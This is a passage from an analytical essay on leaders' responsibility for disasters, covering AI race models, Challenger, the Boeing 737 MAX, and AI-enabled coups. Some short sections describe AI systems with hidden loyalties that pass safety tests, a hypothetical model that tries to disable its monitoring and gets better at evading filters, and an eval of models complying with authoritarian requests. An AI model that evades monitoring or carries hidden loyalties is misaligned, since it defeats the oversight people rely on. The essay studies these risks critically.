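With a lead of 0.2 and the maximum enmity of 1, A can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.4, A can raise its safety level to 0.5, which lowers the chance of disaster to 50 percent. Overtaking A and letting A win would then each be worth 0.3 to B. At an enmity of 0.2, A can take every precaution, and there is no danger. The technology and the lead are the same in all three cases.

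Putting a decent person in charge of team A would not prevent this. Suppose enmity is 1 and A begins with complete safety. B cuts its safety to just below 0.8 and takes the lead. A can retake the lead by giving up a little safety and still be far safer than B, so even a leader who cared only about preventing a disaster would do it. B then cuts again, and so does A. At every step A's leader is right that winning is safer than letting B win, but the race still ends with an 80 percent chance of disaster.

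### How hostility and competition combine

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is random. The table shows the results of applying their formulas to a race in which capability and safety both range from 0 to 1.

| | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, capabilities known | 67% | 42% |
| Two teams, capabilities unknown | 50% | 0% |
| Five teams, capabilities known | 83% | 67% |
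| Five teams, capabilities unknown | 80% | 60% |

When capabilities are known, a race between five teams is about as dangerous as a race between two teams that are twice as hostile. The danger therefore depends on both the number of competitors, which is part of the situation, and their hostility, which is partly a matter of attitude. Competition pushes decent leaders toward risk, and they take more risk when they are more hostile to each other.

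The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes a single race with one winner and equally hostile teams that know exactly how much risk each shortcut adds. It also leaves out laws and enforceable agreements. Some of its results may depend on such details. For example, the table shows more danger when teams know each other's capabilities. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model, by Fudenberg and Koh, in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. In that model, a low risk of a shared disaster sustains perpetual racing and a high risk rules it out.

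Armstrong and colleagues' model appears to leave no room for willful indifference, since every team ranks a disaster as the worst outcome or ties it for worst. Indifference comes back in through the definition of enmity, which is a ratio:

$$e = \frac{\text{loss to the team if a rival succeeds safely}}{\text{loss to the team if there is a disaster}}$$

Two kinds of leader might both count losing to a rival as a loss of 6 points. One kind counts everyone a disaster would hurt and puts the loss from a disaster at 100 points, which makes the enmity 0.06. The other counts only what he would lose himself, 10 points, which makes it 0.6. With a lead of 0.2, two teams under leaders of the first kind would be completely safe, while two teams under leaders of the second kind would face a 67 percent chance of disaster. The second pair's higher risk comes from leaving most of the victims out of the calculation,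 not from hatred.

High enmity is not always a moral failure, however. A leader who believes that a rival state would use the technology to enslave other countries may reasonably regard the rival's success as almost as bad as a disaster. But he may be wrong about the rival, since people are quick to believe the worst of an enemy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could come to tolerate a more than 10 percent risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

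The calculation of *d*/*e* uses only the enmity of the team that is behind, because that team's temptation to overtake limits the leading team's safety. Replacing a callous leader of team A with a kind one would therefore change nothing, while the same change at team B could remove the danger. Anyone who wants to reduce the risk by choosing better leaders would have to improve a competitor's choice of leader, possibly in another country.

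Enmity can also fall without any change in the leaders' character. If the winner had to share the profits, losing would be less bad for the other teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the race model to study such an arrangement. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, sharing discoveries and building trust between nations.

Real people may not behave like the teams in a model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose either "safe" development, which moved them one step forward, or "unsafe" development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the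 group. Each game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round, so players didn't know when it would end.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would choose more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that players with a greater general appetite for risk would make more unsafe choices. The results supported neither prediction. Players took about as many unsafe steps when the maximum was 90 percent as when it was 60. They were more likely to choose unsafe development right after their opponent did, and those who were behind tended to choose it more than those who were ahead.

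This is some evidence that a competitor's behavior matters more than temperament. But Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and the effect of being behind was not significant in every version of the analysis. Players whose first choice was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe choices later, which may reflect a difference between people. Most importantly, the players were gambling with their own winnings, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much they would care about strangers.

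### The leader who refuses

If a leader refuses to take a dangerous step, someone else may take it instead. A rival can overtake her, or her own investors or party can replace her. Heads of AI companies often make this argument about competition. If it is right, even an admirable refusal makes no difference to the outcome.

Whether refusing helps depends on who takes over. Let *k* be the risk of catastrophe if she goes ahead, *r* the chance that someone else goes ahead if she refuses, and *h* the risk of catastrophe if they do. Refusing lowers the risk only if

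$$r \times h < k$$

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent if a leader goes ahead, and there is a 90 percent chance that someone equally careful will replace her if she refuses. Refusing then lowers the total risk to 4.5 percent, which saves 5,000 lives on average if the catastrophe would kill a million people. If her replacement would be twice as dangerous, refusing raises the risk from 5 to 9 percent, and she should stay. A leader who enjoys the job has a motive to overestimate both the chance of being replaced and the recklessness of her replacement.

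Economic growth changed when autocrats died in office, which is one reason to doubt that a country's circumstances always produce the same kind of ruler. Heads of companies may be more like their predecessors, especially if the same investors choose both, and Berry and Fowler's results for chief executives are compatible with that.

The argument also depends on rivals moving at the same speed whatever she does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. The two-team model partly supports this reply. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80 percent if both teams keep racing. If team A drops out, B has no rival and can take every precaution, so the danger disappears. Even if A stays in the race without cutting its safety at all, B can win by cutting its own to just below 0.8, which leaves a danger of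 about 20 percent. A's leader might still hate the result, because her rival would control the technology.

Dropping out helps less when there are more competitors. If one of five teams drops out, the other four still compete with each other. A team with no competitors may also hurry for reasons not included in the model, such as debts or impatient investors. Still, the model shows that a leader who is overtaken can have an effect, since being willing to lose may make the winner safer.

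A better leader can also offer to slow down if others do, to try to change the situation that makes refusal useless. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev could have ended the Cuban missile crisis alone. Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba made it easier for Khrushchev to withdraw the missiles, and the withdrawal made the promise easier to keep. Such an agreement requires two leaders who prefer it to winning and can check what the other is doing. Checking may be harder between companies than it was in Cuba, where missile sites were visible from the air, because even a company's own customers may not be able to see its safety shortcuts.

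The threat of removal varies just as much. A chief executive whose board can quickly dismiss her may well be replaceable. A founder with a controlling stake or a dictator without a party cannot excuse his conduct on those grounds, because nobody can replace him with someone more reckless.

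## Disasters in organizations whose leaders meant no harm

Rivals can push a decent leader toward a dangerous decision, and so can the leader's own organization. Hundreds of people may supply the information behind one decision. Each of them can act reasonably while their combined actions lead toward disaster, and replacing the leader might then change little.

People often suspect something worse, that managers knew the danger and judged the money or the schedule to be worth it. In 1984 Robert Kagan and John Scholz called such managers "amoral calculators". An amoral calculator breaks a safety rule whenever

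$$G > p \times F$$

where *G* is what the company gains, *p* is the chance of a penalty and *F* is its size. If skipping a test saves $10 million and carries a 10 percent chance of a $50 million fine, he skips it. The obvious remedy is a bigger fine or a better chance of catching him.

The standard example is the Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. A Ford document valued a human life at $200,000 and found that preventing fires would cost more than the deaths. But the law professor Gary Schwartz pointed out in 1991 that Ford wrote the document for federal regulators, that it was about rollovers rather than rear-end collisions, and that the $200,000 figure came from the regulators.

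In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1998) argued that researchers often assumed this kind of calculation but seldom tested for it. She cited a study that found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies. Her own evidence came from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

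### How NASA came to accept a failing seal

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift each space shuttle. Their steel segments met at joints, where two thin rubber O-rings kept the hot gas inside, the second as a backup for the first. On January 28, 1986, gas escaped through a joint and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

Vaughan concluded that the Challenger launch was a mistake and not misconduct. It had at first looked like amoral calculation, because NASA needed frequent flights to earn money from satellite companies and managers had overruled engineers who warned against launching in the cold. Vaughan reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 onward, using an archive of more than 200,000 documents from NASA and its contractors.

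The table shows what happened to the seals in those years, based on the findings of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the work.

| Date | What engineers found | Why flights went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | In a pressure test, the joint opens when it should close | Thiokol doubts that this will cause significant problems |
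| November 1981 | Hot gas eats 0.053 inches into a ring on the second flight | Thiokol blames holes in the protective putty, and NASA's top-level review for the next flight never hears of the damage |
| December 1982 | Marshall accepts that the backup ring may not work | NASA waives its rule requiring a backup |
| February 1984 | Gas damages two more rings | Thiokol calculates that erosion cannot exceed 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing still seals in a test |
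| January 1985 | Soot gets past the first ring on the coldest launch so far, at 53°F | Thiokol calls the condition "not desirable but ... acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A first ring fails to seal and loses 0.171 inches, and its backup erodes too | Marshall's booster manager imposes a formal launch constraint, then waives it for each later flight |

Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance, in which an organization comes to accept warning signs as normal because earlier ones did no harm. The engineers expected some damage, because the shuttle was a new design and NASA meant to reuse it. They found a cause for each incident and fixed it. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that NASA came to regard the seals as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept returning.

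Some fixes increased the damage to the seals. Technicians checked each joint for leaks by pumping in air. Raising the pressure made the check more reliable but also blew holes in the putty that shielded the seals. In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damaged or scorched seals rose from 12 percent to 56 percent after one pressure increase and to 88 percent after another. NASA and Thiokol knew about this side effect and kept the higher pressure.

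Vaughan gives two reasons why nobody overturned the team's judgment. Congress had approved the shuttle as a vehicle that would largely pay for itself, so engineers as well as managers were reluctant to halt flights for long tests. Senior reviewers also depended on what the booster team told them, since a shuttle had 60 million parts. She calls this dependence "structural secrecy" because it kept people ignorant without anyone having to hide anything.

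Her claim that most launches had no booster anomalies, which made each anomaly look like an isolated event, fits the record only loosely. Most of the first nine flights had none, but 12 of the last 15 before Challenger came back with damage or heat marks on at least one booster seal, according to the Commission's list. Her description better fits the "field joints" between booster segments, the type that failed on Challenger. These showed damage on 7 of the 23 flights whose boosters NASA recovered.

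### The night before the launch

Forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time. On the evening of January 27, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed the rubber seals by telephone. Thiokol's engineers had tested how well a seal followed the metal as a joint opened. At 100°F the seal stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared using a cold seal to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F.

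NASA's managers objected. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled, but that he would not launch against the advice of the contractor, Thiokol. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters, reportedly asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. He testified that he might have used some of those words, but that he was questioning whether the data justified a new launch rule on the eve of a launch.

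Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior executive present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol reversed its recommendation not to launch. A contractor normally had to prove that it was ready, but Lund later said of NASA's managers, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready."

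Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, decided not to pass the dispute upward. At about five the next morning, he and Mulloy told the director of Marshall that Thiokol had raised a concern and that everyone had agreed to launch. The two more senior officials in the launch chain, Arnold Aldrich and Jesse Moore, did not know about the concern or that Mulloy had waived the constraint on the seals six times in a row. The Commission concluded that the people who approved the launch would very probably have called it off if they had known all the facts.

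Vaughan argues that the participants followed their usual procedures in a situation those procedures did not fit. NASA expected numbers, but the engineers' hurriedly prepared charts contained errors. Listeners in Florida and Alabama could not hear that Thiokol's engineers still objected. All but one of those engineers expected further damage but not a catastrophe.

Better numbers were already in the files. Someone on the call pointed out that soot had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F, which made temperature look unimportant. Nobody plotted all the flights, including those without damage. The Commission's list shows damage to field joints on all four flights colder than 65°F and on only 3 of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

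$$\frac{\binom{7}{4}}{\binom{23}{4}} = \frac{35}{8855}$$

or about 1 in 250. This overstates the case a little, because the cutoff of 65°F comes from looking at the results, and all four cold flights took place after NASA had raised the leak-test pressure. Counting only flights after that change, the chance is still about 1 in 90.

### The case against the managers

Vaughan's claim that no one broke any rules conflicts with the Commission's findings. NASA required Marshall in writing to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and the Commission found that managers at that level apparently did not know about this one. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission held that managers there and at Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous. Six months before the launch, Boisjoly had written to Lund that a failure could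 kill the crew.

Even if the managers followed every rule, they could still be at fault for giving too little weight to seven people's lives.

The physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 flights, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Over 25 flights, the chance of at least one loss was about 22 percent by the engineers' estimate and about 1 in 4,000 by the managers'. The record of earlier rockets was closer to the engineers' estimate, since 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rockets had failed. Over the whole shuttle program, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

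Officials had also claimed that the seals had a "safety factor of three" because gas had burned only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring would fail. Feynman replied that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through, the design has failed and there is no safety factor at all.

Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' confidence in the shuttle, but did not decide between them. They may have exaggerated its reliability to keep government money coming, or they may have sincerely believed their reliability estimate because they communicated so badly with their own engineers. The first would be a moral failure, while the second could be negligence or structural secrecy.

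His strongest evidence against blaming the situation alone was that the people who checked NASA's flight software had not let their standards slip. An independent group tested each program as a suspicious customer would, and treated any error it found as very serious. They worked for the same agency on the same shuttle, so a slow decline in standards was not inevitable. But software is easier to test safely than a rocket, and managers had recently suggested cutting the software tests to save money.

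In 2003 NASA lost the shuttle Columbia after a piece of insulating foam damaged its wing. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The investigators concluded that NASA had repeated the pattern that led to the Challenger disaster. Different people were in charge by then, which is good evidence that the cause was structural. But this doesn't clear the later leaders, because they could have read about what went wrong the first time.

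### Accidents that come as a surprise

Thiokol's engineers knew which part might fail, but in *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow was more concerned with accidents that nobody could have predicted in detail. He argued that such accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that have complex interactions and are tightly coupled. Complex interactions allow small failures to combine in ways that designers did not plan for and operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that trouble spreads before anyone can stop it.

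A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a blunder in one department rarely ruins the others. A nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Testing its parts one at a time is not enough, because even a system with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs of parts that might affect each other, and safety devices add more parts. Managers also face a dilemma, because operators need both the freedom to deal with surprises and strict central control to react quickly and uniformly.

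If Perrow is right, a conscientious chief executive will run such a plant more safely than a callous one but can't make it safe. The decision to build it is still open to moral criticism. Perrow thought societies should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers in California replied by studying "high-reliability organizations", which do dangerous work with very few serious accidents. On one American aircraft carrier, a sailor reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Commanders had the planes already in the air land elsewhere until the crew found the tool, and the next day they honored the sailor at a ceremony. The researchers attribute reliability partly to leaders who put safety first, pay for backup systems, and reward people for admitting mistakes.

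The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He expected the high-reliability theory to do better, but found a long series of near-accidents. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth shot at an intruder that was probably a bear. This set off alarms at other bases, and faulty wiring at one in Wisconsin triggered the signal for pilots to take off in nuclear-armed planes. An officer stopped them on the runway.

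Sagan's cases show that good discipline doesn't remove the danger, but they don't show that leaders make no difference to it. The high-reliability studies are limited too, because the researchers chose organizations that were successful, and some unsafe organizations may have had equally devoted leaders. A peacetime navy can also take time to look for a lost tool without losing customers to a competitor.

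### Harm that passes through many hands

When hundreds of people contribute to a disaster, each can blame someone else. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this "the problem of many hands" in 1980. He rejected two common answers as general rules. Blaming whoever is at the top can condemn someone who had no part in the decision, and blaming the whole organization treats a clerk and a director alike.

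He proposed judging each person separately. Someone is responsible if his act or omission helped cause the harm and he did not act under compulsion or in excusable ignorance. Several people can each be fully responsible, so finding another person responsible doesn't reduce anyone else's responsibility. The fact that someone else would have done the same is not an excuse.

Thompson's later work dealt with a harder case, in which everyone did a limited job properly but the jobs combined to cause harm. He suggested looking for the people who designed that arrangement or had the power to change it. At NASA, this means looking beyond Mulloy to the agency's heads, Congress and the White House. Vaughan says they created the conditions for the accident by promising cheap, routine flights. She finds no intent to harm in the bargains they made, but negligence doesn't require intent.

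### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading set off a program called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

A committee of the US House of Representatives published its investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX in September 2020. Boeing had launched the plane in 2011 to compete with a new Airbus, and it wanted airlines to be able to use their existing 737 pilots without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required such training. Minutes of a 2013 meeting record a concern that presenting MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, as a new function could mean more certification and training work.

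The committee also found specific warnings, including one from 2012, when a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. The plane carried two of the sensors MCAS relied on, but Boeing designed the program to use only one at a time.

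The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the employees who answered reported undue pressure. After the first crash, the agency's staff estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

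There is less evidence about what Boeing's top executives knew before the first crash. In 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with conspiring to defraud the regulator. According to the settlement, two technical pilots had deceived the regulator about MCAS, and senior management had not facilitated the misconduct. A jury later acquitted the only pilot prosecutors charged.

The case against the executives is stronger for the months between the crashes. They knew by then that MCAS had contributed to 189 deaths, and they kept the plane in service. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, told Congress in 2019 that Boeing would have decided differently if it had known what it learned later. In 2022, without admitting or denying the findings, he paid $1 million to settle a Securities and Exchange Commission charge that he had misled investors about the plane's safety.

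Competition with Airbus explains why Boeing hurried, but not why it relied on one sensor when the plane had two. The regulator's failure does not excuse Boeing either, because the agency couldn't properly judge a system that Boeing had described misleadingly. The pressure on employees came partly from promises Boeing's managers had made, so explanations that blame the organization and those that blame its leaders partly overlap.

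Replacing Dennis Muilenburg as chief executive did not solve Boeing's problems. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled four bolts. But Muilenburg's successor had sat on Boeing's board since 2009, so we can infer little from this about what a real outsider would have done.

### Accidents at AI companies

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) applies this research to AI developers. It treats organizational accidents as a separate danger from malicious use and competition, and uses the Challenger disaster to introduce them. Rocket and nuclear engineers have accidents even though they understand the physics of their machines, and AI developers can't fully explain how their systems work. In one of the paper's examples, OpenAI researchers accidentally reversed a sign in their code, which trained a language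 model to produce sexually explicit text.

Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend measures like those of high-reliability organizations. They say an AI developer should have a chief risk officer and an internal audit team, and at least 30 percent of its research scientists should work on safety. Leaders decide whether to adopt these measures, so they remain responsible even under this argument. Hendrycks and his co-authors also think that a failure to stop AI races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe, which limits what a good safety culture in one company could achieve.

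Normalization of deviance could happen at such a company much as it did at NASA. Suppose a model tries to switch off its monitoring in one test in a thousand. The developer adds a filter, releases the model, and nothing bad happens. The next model tries it in one test in two hundred, and the team approves the release because the filter worked last time. But the new model may be better at getting past the filter, so the earlier success is weak evidence that the new model is safe.

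AI developers may also find it harder than an aircraft carrier's crew to become highly reliable. The crew practices the same operations thousands of times, while a developer keeps replacing its product with one that can do new things. Vaughan could study NASA closely because investigators had put its internal records in a public archive. Without similar access to an AI company, outsiders can read its safety policies but cannot easily tell whether managers listen to an engineer who objects to a release.

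### Knowing, finding out and building the system

Three questions help to separate a leader's moral failure from an organizational accident.

1. Did the leader know of the danger?
2. If not, could the leader have found out cheaply, compared with the harm at stake?
3. If finding out was difficult, had the leader built or kept the system that made it difficult?

Mulloy knew about the damaged seals but says he judged the risk acceptable. He and the engineers could have discovered how cold affected the seals by plotting data from 23 flights, which would have taken a few hours, with seven lives at stake. Moore and Aldrich did not know about the dispute. They could have found out by asking whether any engineer still objected, but they had no particular reason to ask that night. The case against NASA's leadership therefore depends mostly on the third question. Senior officials had set a flight schedule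 that discouraged delay, and they relied on reviews that gave them only the booster team's conclusions.

The Boeing managers who approved MCAS could have found out that it was dangerous by asking what would happen if its one sensor failed, which counts against them. After the first crash, the executives already knew that MCAS could be deadly.

The third question is hard to answer because no leader can read everything, so every large organization filters what reaches the top. A leader who sets up the filter to avoid knowing is willfully blind, but one who sets it up to save time is at fault only if there were signs that it was stopping serious warnings. How the organization treated the last person who brought bad news is often such a sign. The carrier's commanders honored the sailor who reported losing a tool, while Mao dismissed the defense minister who criticized the Great Leap Forward.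 After that, Mao could not reasonably take his officials' silence about hunger as evidence that people had enough to eat.

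## How advanced AI could free leaders from needing other people

A leader's subordinates can keep bad news from him, but they can also refuse to do what he wants. A ruler can't arrest thousands of opponents on his own. He needs police to find them, clerks to keep the files and guards to watch the prisons, and any of these people can refuse, warn the victims or resign. A chief executive who wants to hide a dangerous fault needs the engineers who know about it to keep quiet.

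AI that could do these people's jobs would weaken this check. A leader's character would then matter more, because fewer people could stop him from doing what he wanted.

### How many supporters a ruler needs

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow explained rulers' behavior by how many supporters they need to stay in office. They called these supporters the "winning coalition". In a democracy the coalition is a large share of the voters, while in a dictatorship it may be a few hundred officers and officials.

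Suppose a ruler has $1 billion to spend on keeping his supporters loyal. If he needs 1,000 of them, he can give each $1 million. If he needs 10 million, each would get only $100, and he would win more support by spending the money on schools and roads that everyone can use. On this theory, democracies can treat their citizens better even if their leaders are no kinder, because even a selfish leader there has to please many people.

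AI could make the winning coalition, the people whose support a ruler needs to stay in power, smaller than it has ever been. If a few technicians could keep an automated army and civil service running, the ruler would have little need to bribe officers or please voters. Everyone else's welfare would then depend mostly on whether the ruler cared about them.

80,000 Hours' *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* applies a similar idea to economic history. According to the episode's summary, democracy flourished partly because industrial countries needed educated and empowered citizens to use new technology and stay competitive, and AI as capable as people will reverse this. The historical claim is open to doubt, because Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had educated workforces without being democracies. But both regimes still had to train and feed their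 workers, which a ruler who relied on machines would not have to do.

### When people refuse

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners, including the defense minister and the head of the KGB, confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea and declared a state of emergency. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, defied them from the parliament building in Moscow, with thousands of supporters outside. The plotters planned to storm the building on the night of August 20. Officers of Alpha, the KGB commando unit at the center of the plan, refused to take part. The attack never came, and the coup collapsed the next day. Other commanders were wavering too, so it is hard to say how much of the coup's failure was due to Alpha alone.

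One person's refusal can also achieve nothing. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors removed him, his army went in under other officers, and he spent years in prison.

A little arithmetic shows why numbers matter. If an order needs *n* people to carry it out, and each refuses with probability *p* regardless of the others, the chance that nobody refuses is

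$$(1-p)^n$$

If an order needs 100 people and each has a 2 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them obey is about 13 percent. If obedient machines replace 90 of them, it rises to about 82 percent. This calculation assumes that people decide independently, but soldiers watch what their comrades do. A ruler can also replace the people who refuse, as China's leaders did, though he has to find replacements and cannot be sure that they will obey.

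### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

The fullest account of this danger is *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published in 2025 for Forethought, a research organization. They argue that AI more capable than people at most kinds of work could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They identify three ways this could happen.

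A leader could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that follow only his orders. Each replacement might look like ordinary modernization, and some would save money. The change would be dangerous because a soldier swears an oath to a constitution and can be punished for obeying a plainly illegal order, whereas an AI system obeys whoever it was trained to obey.

The systems could also have hidden loyalties. The people who build an AI system could secretly make it favor them, and it could still pass its safety tests. Customers who trust it, possibly including an army, could then use it. The builders would not need to persuade the army's officers to join a plot.

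The third route is exclusive access. If only a few people could use the strongest systems, they might gain a decisive advantage in planning, persuasion, weapons research or cyberattacks while everyone else relied on weaker tools. They could build up power for some time before anyone else noticed.

All three routes are forecasts about AI systems more capable than those of 2025. No one has yet staged a coup in this way, so the report's case is based on the mechanism. A leader wouldn't have to be cruel to take any of these routes, because he could sincerely think he is rescuing his country.

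### Presidents, chief executives and generals

The routes suit different leaders, because each starts with some of what a coup requires and lacks the rest.

| Leader | Already has | Would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Head of state | Legal authority, an army and police | Advanced AI, often from a private company |
| Chief executive of a frontier developer | The strongest systems and control over their training | Soldiers and legal authority |
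| Military commander | Troops and weapons | Legal authority, advanced AI and other officers' support |

A head of state is best placed to replace people with AI openly, because he can order the armed forces to automate and call officials who resist insubordinate. A chief executive has no army, so the more likely dangers are hidden loyalties in AI systems and exclusive access to them. He may also know what a new system can do months before any regulator does. A military commander has usually needed other officers to join him. Automated forces would reduce that need, but he would probably have to get his AI from someone else, who might keep some control over it.

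The three may also need one another. A president without an AI company and an executive without an army each have reason to cooperate with the other and to fear being cheated.

In a fictional story by Critch and Tsimerman about how a company might come to rival a state, robotics companies run their own mines and factories and can defend themselves. Employees begin to see the company as their protector, and those who still trust the government quit, leaving only people hostile to it. The story is not evidence that this will happen, but it illustrates a weakness in resignation as a check on leaders. When the people most willing to object leave, the leader faces less opposition from those who stay.

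### A perfectly obedient system under a bad principal

Much AI safety research tries to make a system do what its "principal", the person or group it acts for, actually wants. Success would prevent many accidents, but it would not help if the principal were cruel or fanatical, because the system would carry out the principal's aims more competently than any human staff could. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that the worst futures may come from fanatics using AI that follows their intentions, rather than from AI that escapes control.

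Some researchers have proposed the more ambitious goal of building a system that does what its principal would want if he knew more, had thought longer and were closer to the person he wished to be. This might help a principal who was merely misinformed. But a fanatic may wish to be more devout and unwavering, not more thoughtful, and he may regard any change to his beliefs as heresy.

Althaus and his co-authors imagine the leader of a theocracy who gains control of very powerful AI in 2040. He has overseen the torture and execution of thousands of people. To correct his beliefs, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. An AI devoted to his interests might spare him that pain and change the world to fit his beliefs instead. They also mention Yigal Amir, who assassinated Israel's prime minister in 1995, apparently in part to make scripture's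 predictions come true.

This argument works best against people who most want to be proved right. Althaus and his co-authors accept that many fanatics can reform, so further reflection might change some of them, though nobody could be sure in advance which ones. A sadist poses a simpler problem, because he can know every relevant fact and still enjoy other people's pain.

A developer could instead train the system to follow written principles, even when its user wants something else. That is safer if reasonable people choose the principles, but fanatics may choose a holy book or *Mein Kampf*.

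### One leader's faults made permanent

When a ruler dies, his country often has a chance to correct his policies, as the Soviet Union did after Stalin. In the fourteenth century BC the pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of Egypt's traditional gods and raised monuments to the sun disc Aten. After he died, Egyptians returned to the old gods and demolished many of the monuments.

Althaus and Baumann worried that technology might keep such a ruler alive indefinitely, but his control might also outlast his death. If AI systems ran his police and army and kept enforcing his instructions after he died, his successors could be powerless to change anything. Even his honest mistakes would then become permanent. But a decent ruler might be more willing to leave room for correction than a fanatic, who regards doubt as a sin and so has a reason to prevent it.

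People who want permanent power may therefore be worse than leaders in general. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 leaders have a serious moral failing, and that 90% of them would make their rule permanent if they could, compared with 10% of the 900 decent leaders. Then 90 leaders from each group would do it, and half of all permanent rulers would be bad, although only a tenth of leaders are. These figures are invented, but bad leaders will make up a larger share of permanent rulers than of leaders in general whenever they are more likely than decent leaders to want permanent rule.

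### What might still hold such a leader back

Rival powers with similar AI could stop a leader from conquering them, but they would be much less able to protect his own subjects. Outside powers did not rescue the victims of Stalin's purges, and a ruler with automated police could be secure at home even if rival powers were as strong as he was. The rivals' own safety also depends on staying close behind in AI. If AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months might grow.

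At first, people will have to supply the factories, electricity, chips and spare parts that machines need, so strikes and sabotage would remain possible. Software can draft orders and search files long before robots can guard streets, so a ruler could probably do without clerks and analysts before he could do without soldiers. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, countries gradually automate mining, farming and manufacturing until they rely much less on foreign trade. If that happened, economic sanctions would be much less effective.

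The leader would also have to trust the machines. A dictator who dismisses his officers can no longer use them to control his AI, and if its aims differ from his, he has made it easier for the AI to take over. A prudent dictator might keep some people for that reason, but a reckless one might not, and the result would be worse for his country than either human or mechanical subordinates alone.

### Do current systems refuse?

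Developers could try to replace the check that soldiers provide by training AI systems to refuse unlawful orders. This might work better than relying on soldiers, because copies of one system will tend to make the same decision. If the system reliably refuses to help with a coup, a leader can't get around it by trying another copy. But for the same reason, one flaw in the training could make every copy obey.

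Two studies from 2026 tested how current AI systems respond to requests about power. Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five systems on 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarians, such as mass surveillance and strategic disinformation. Some of the scenarios were set inside companies. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resisted every direct request, and Google's resisted most. The model from Elon Musk's xAI complied with half, and the one from the Chinese developer DeepSeek complied with nearly 80 percent.

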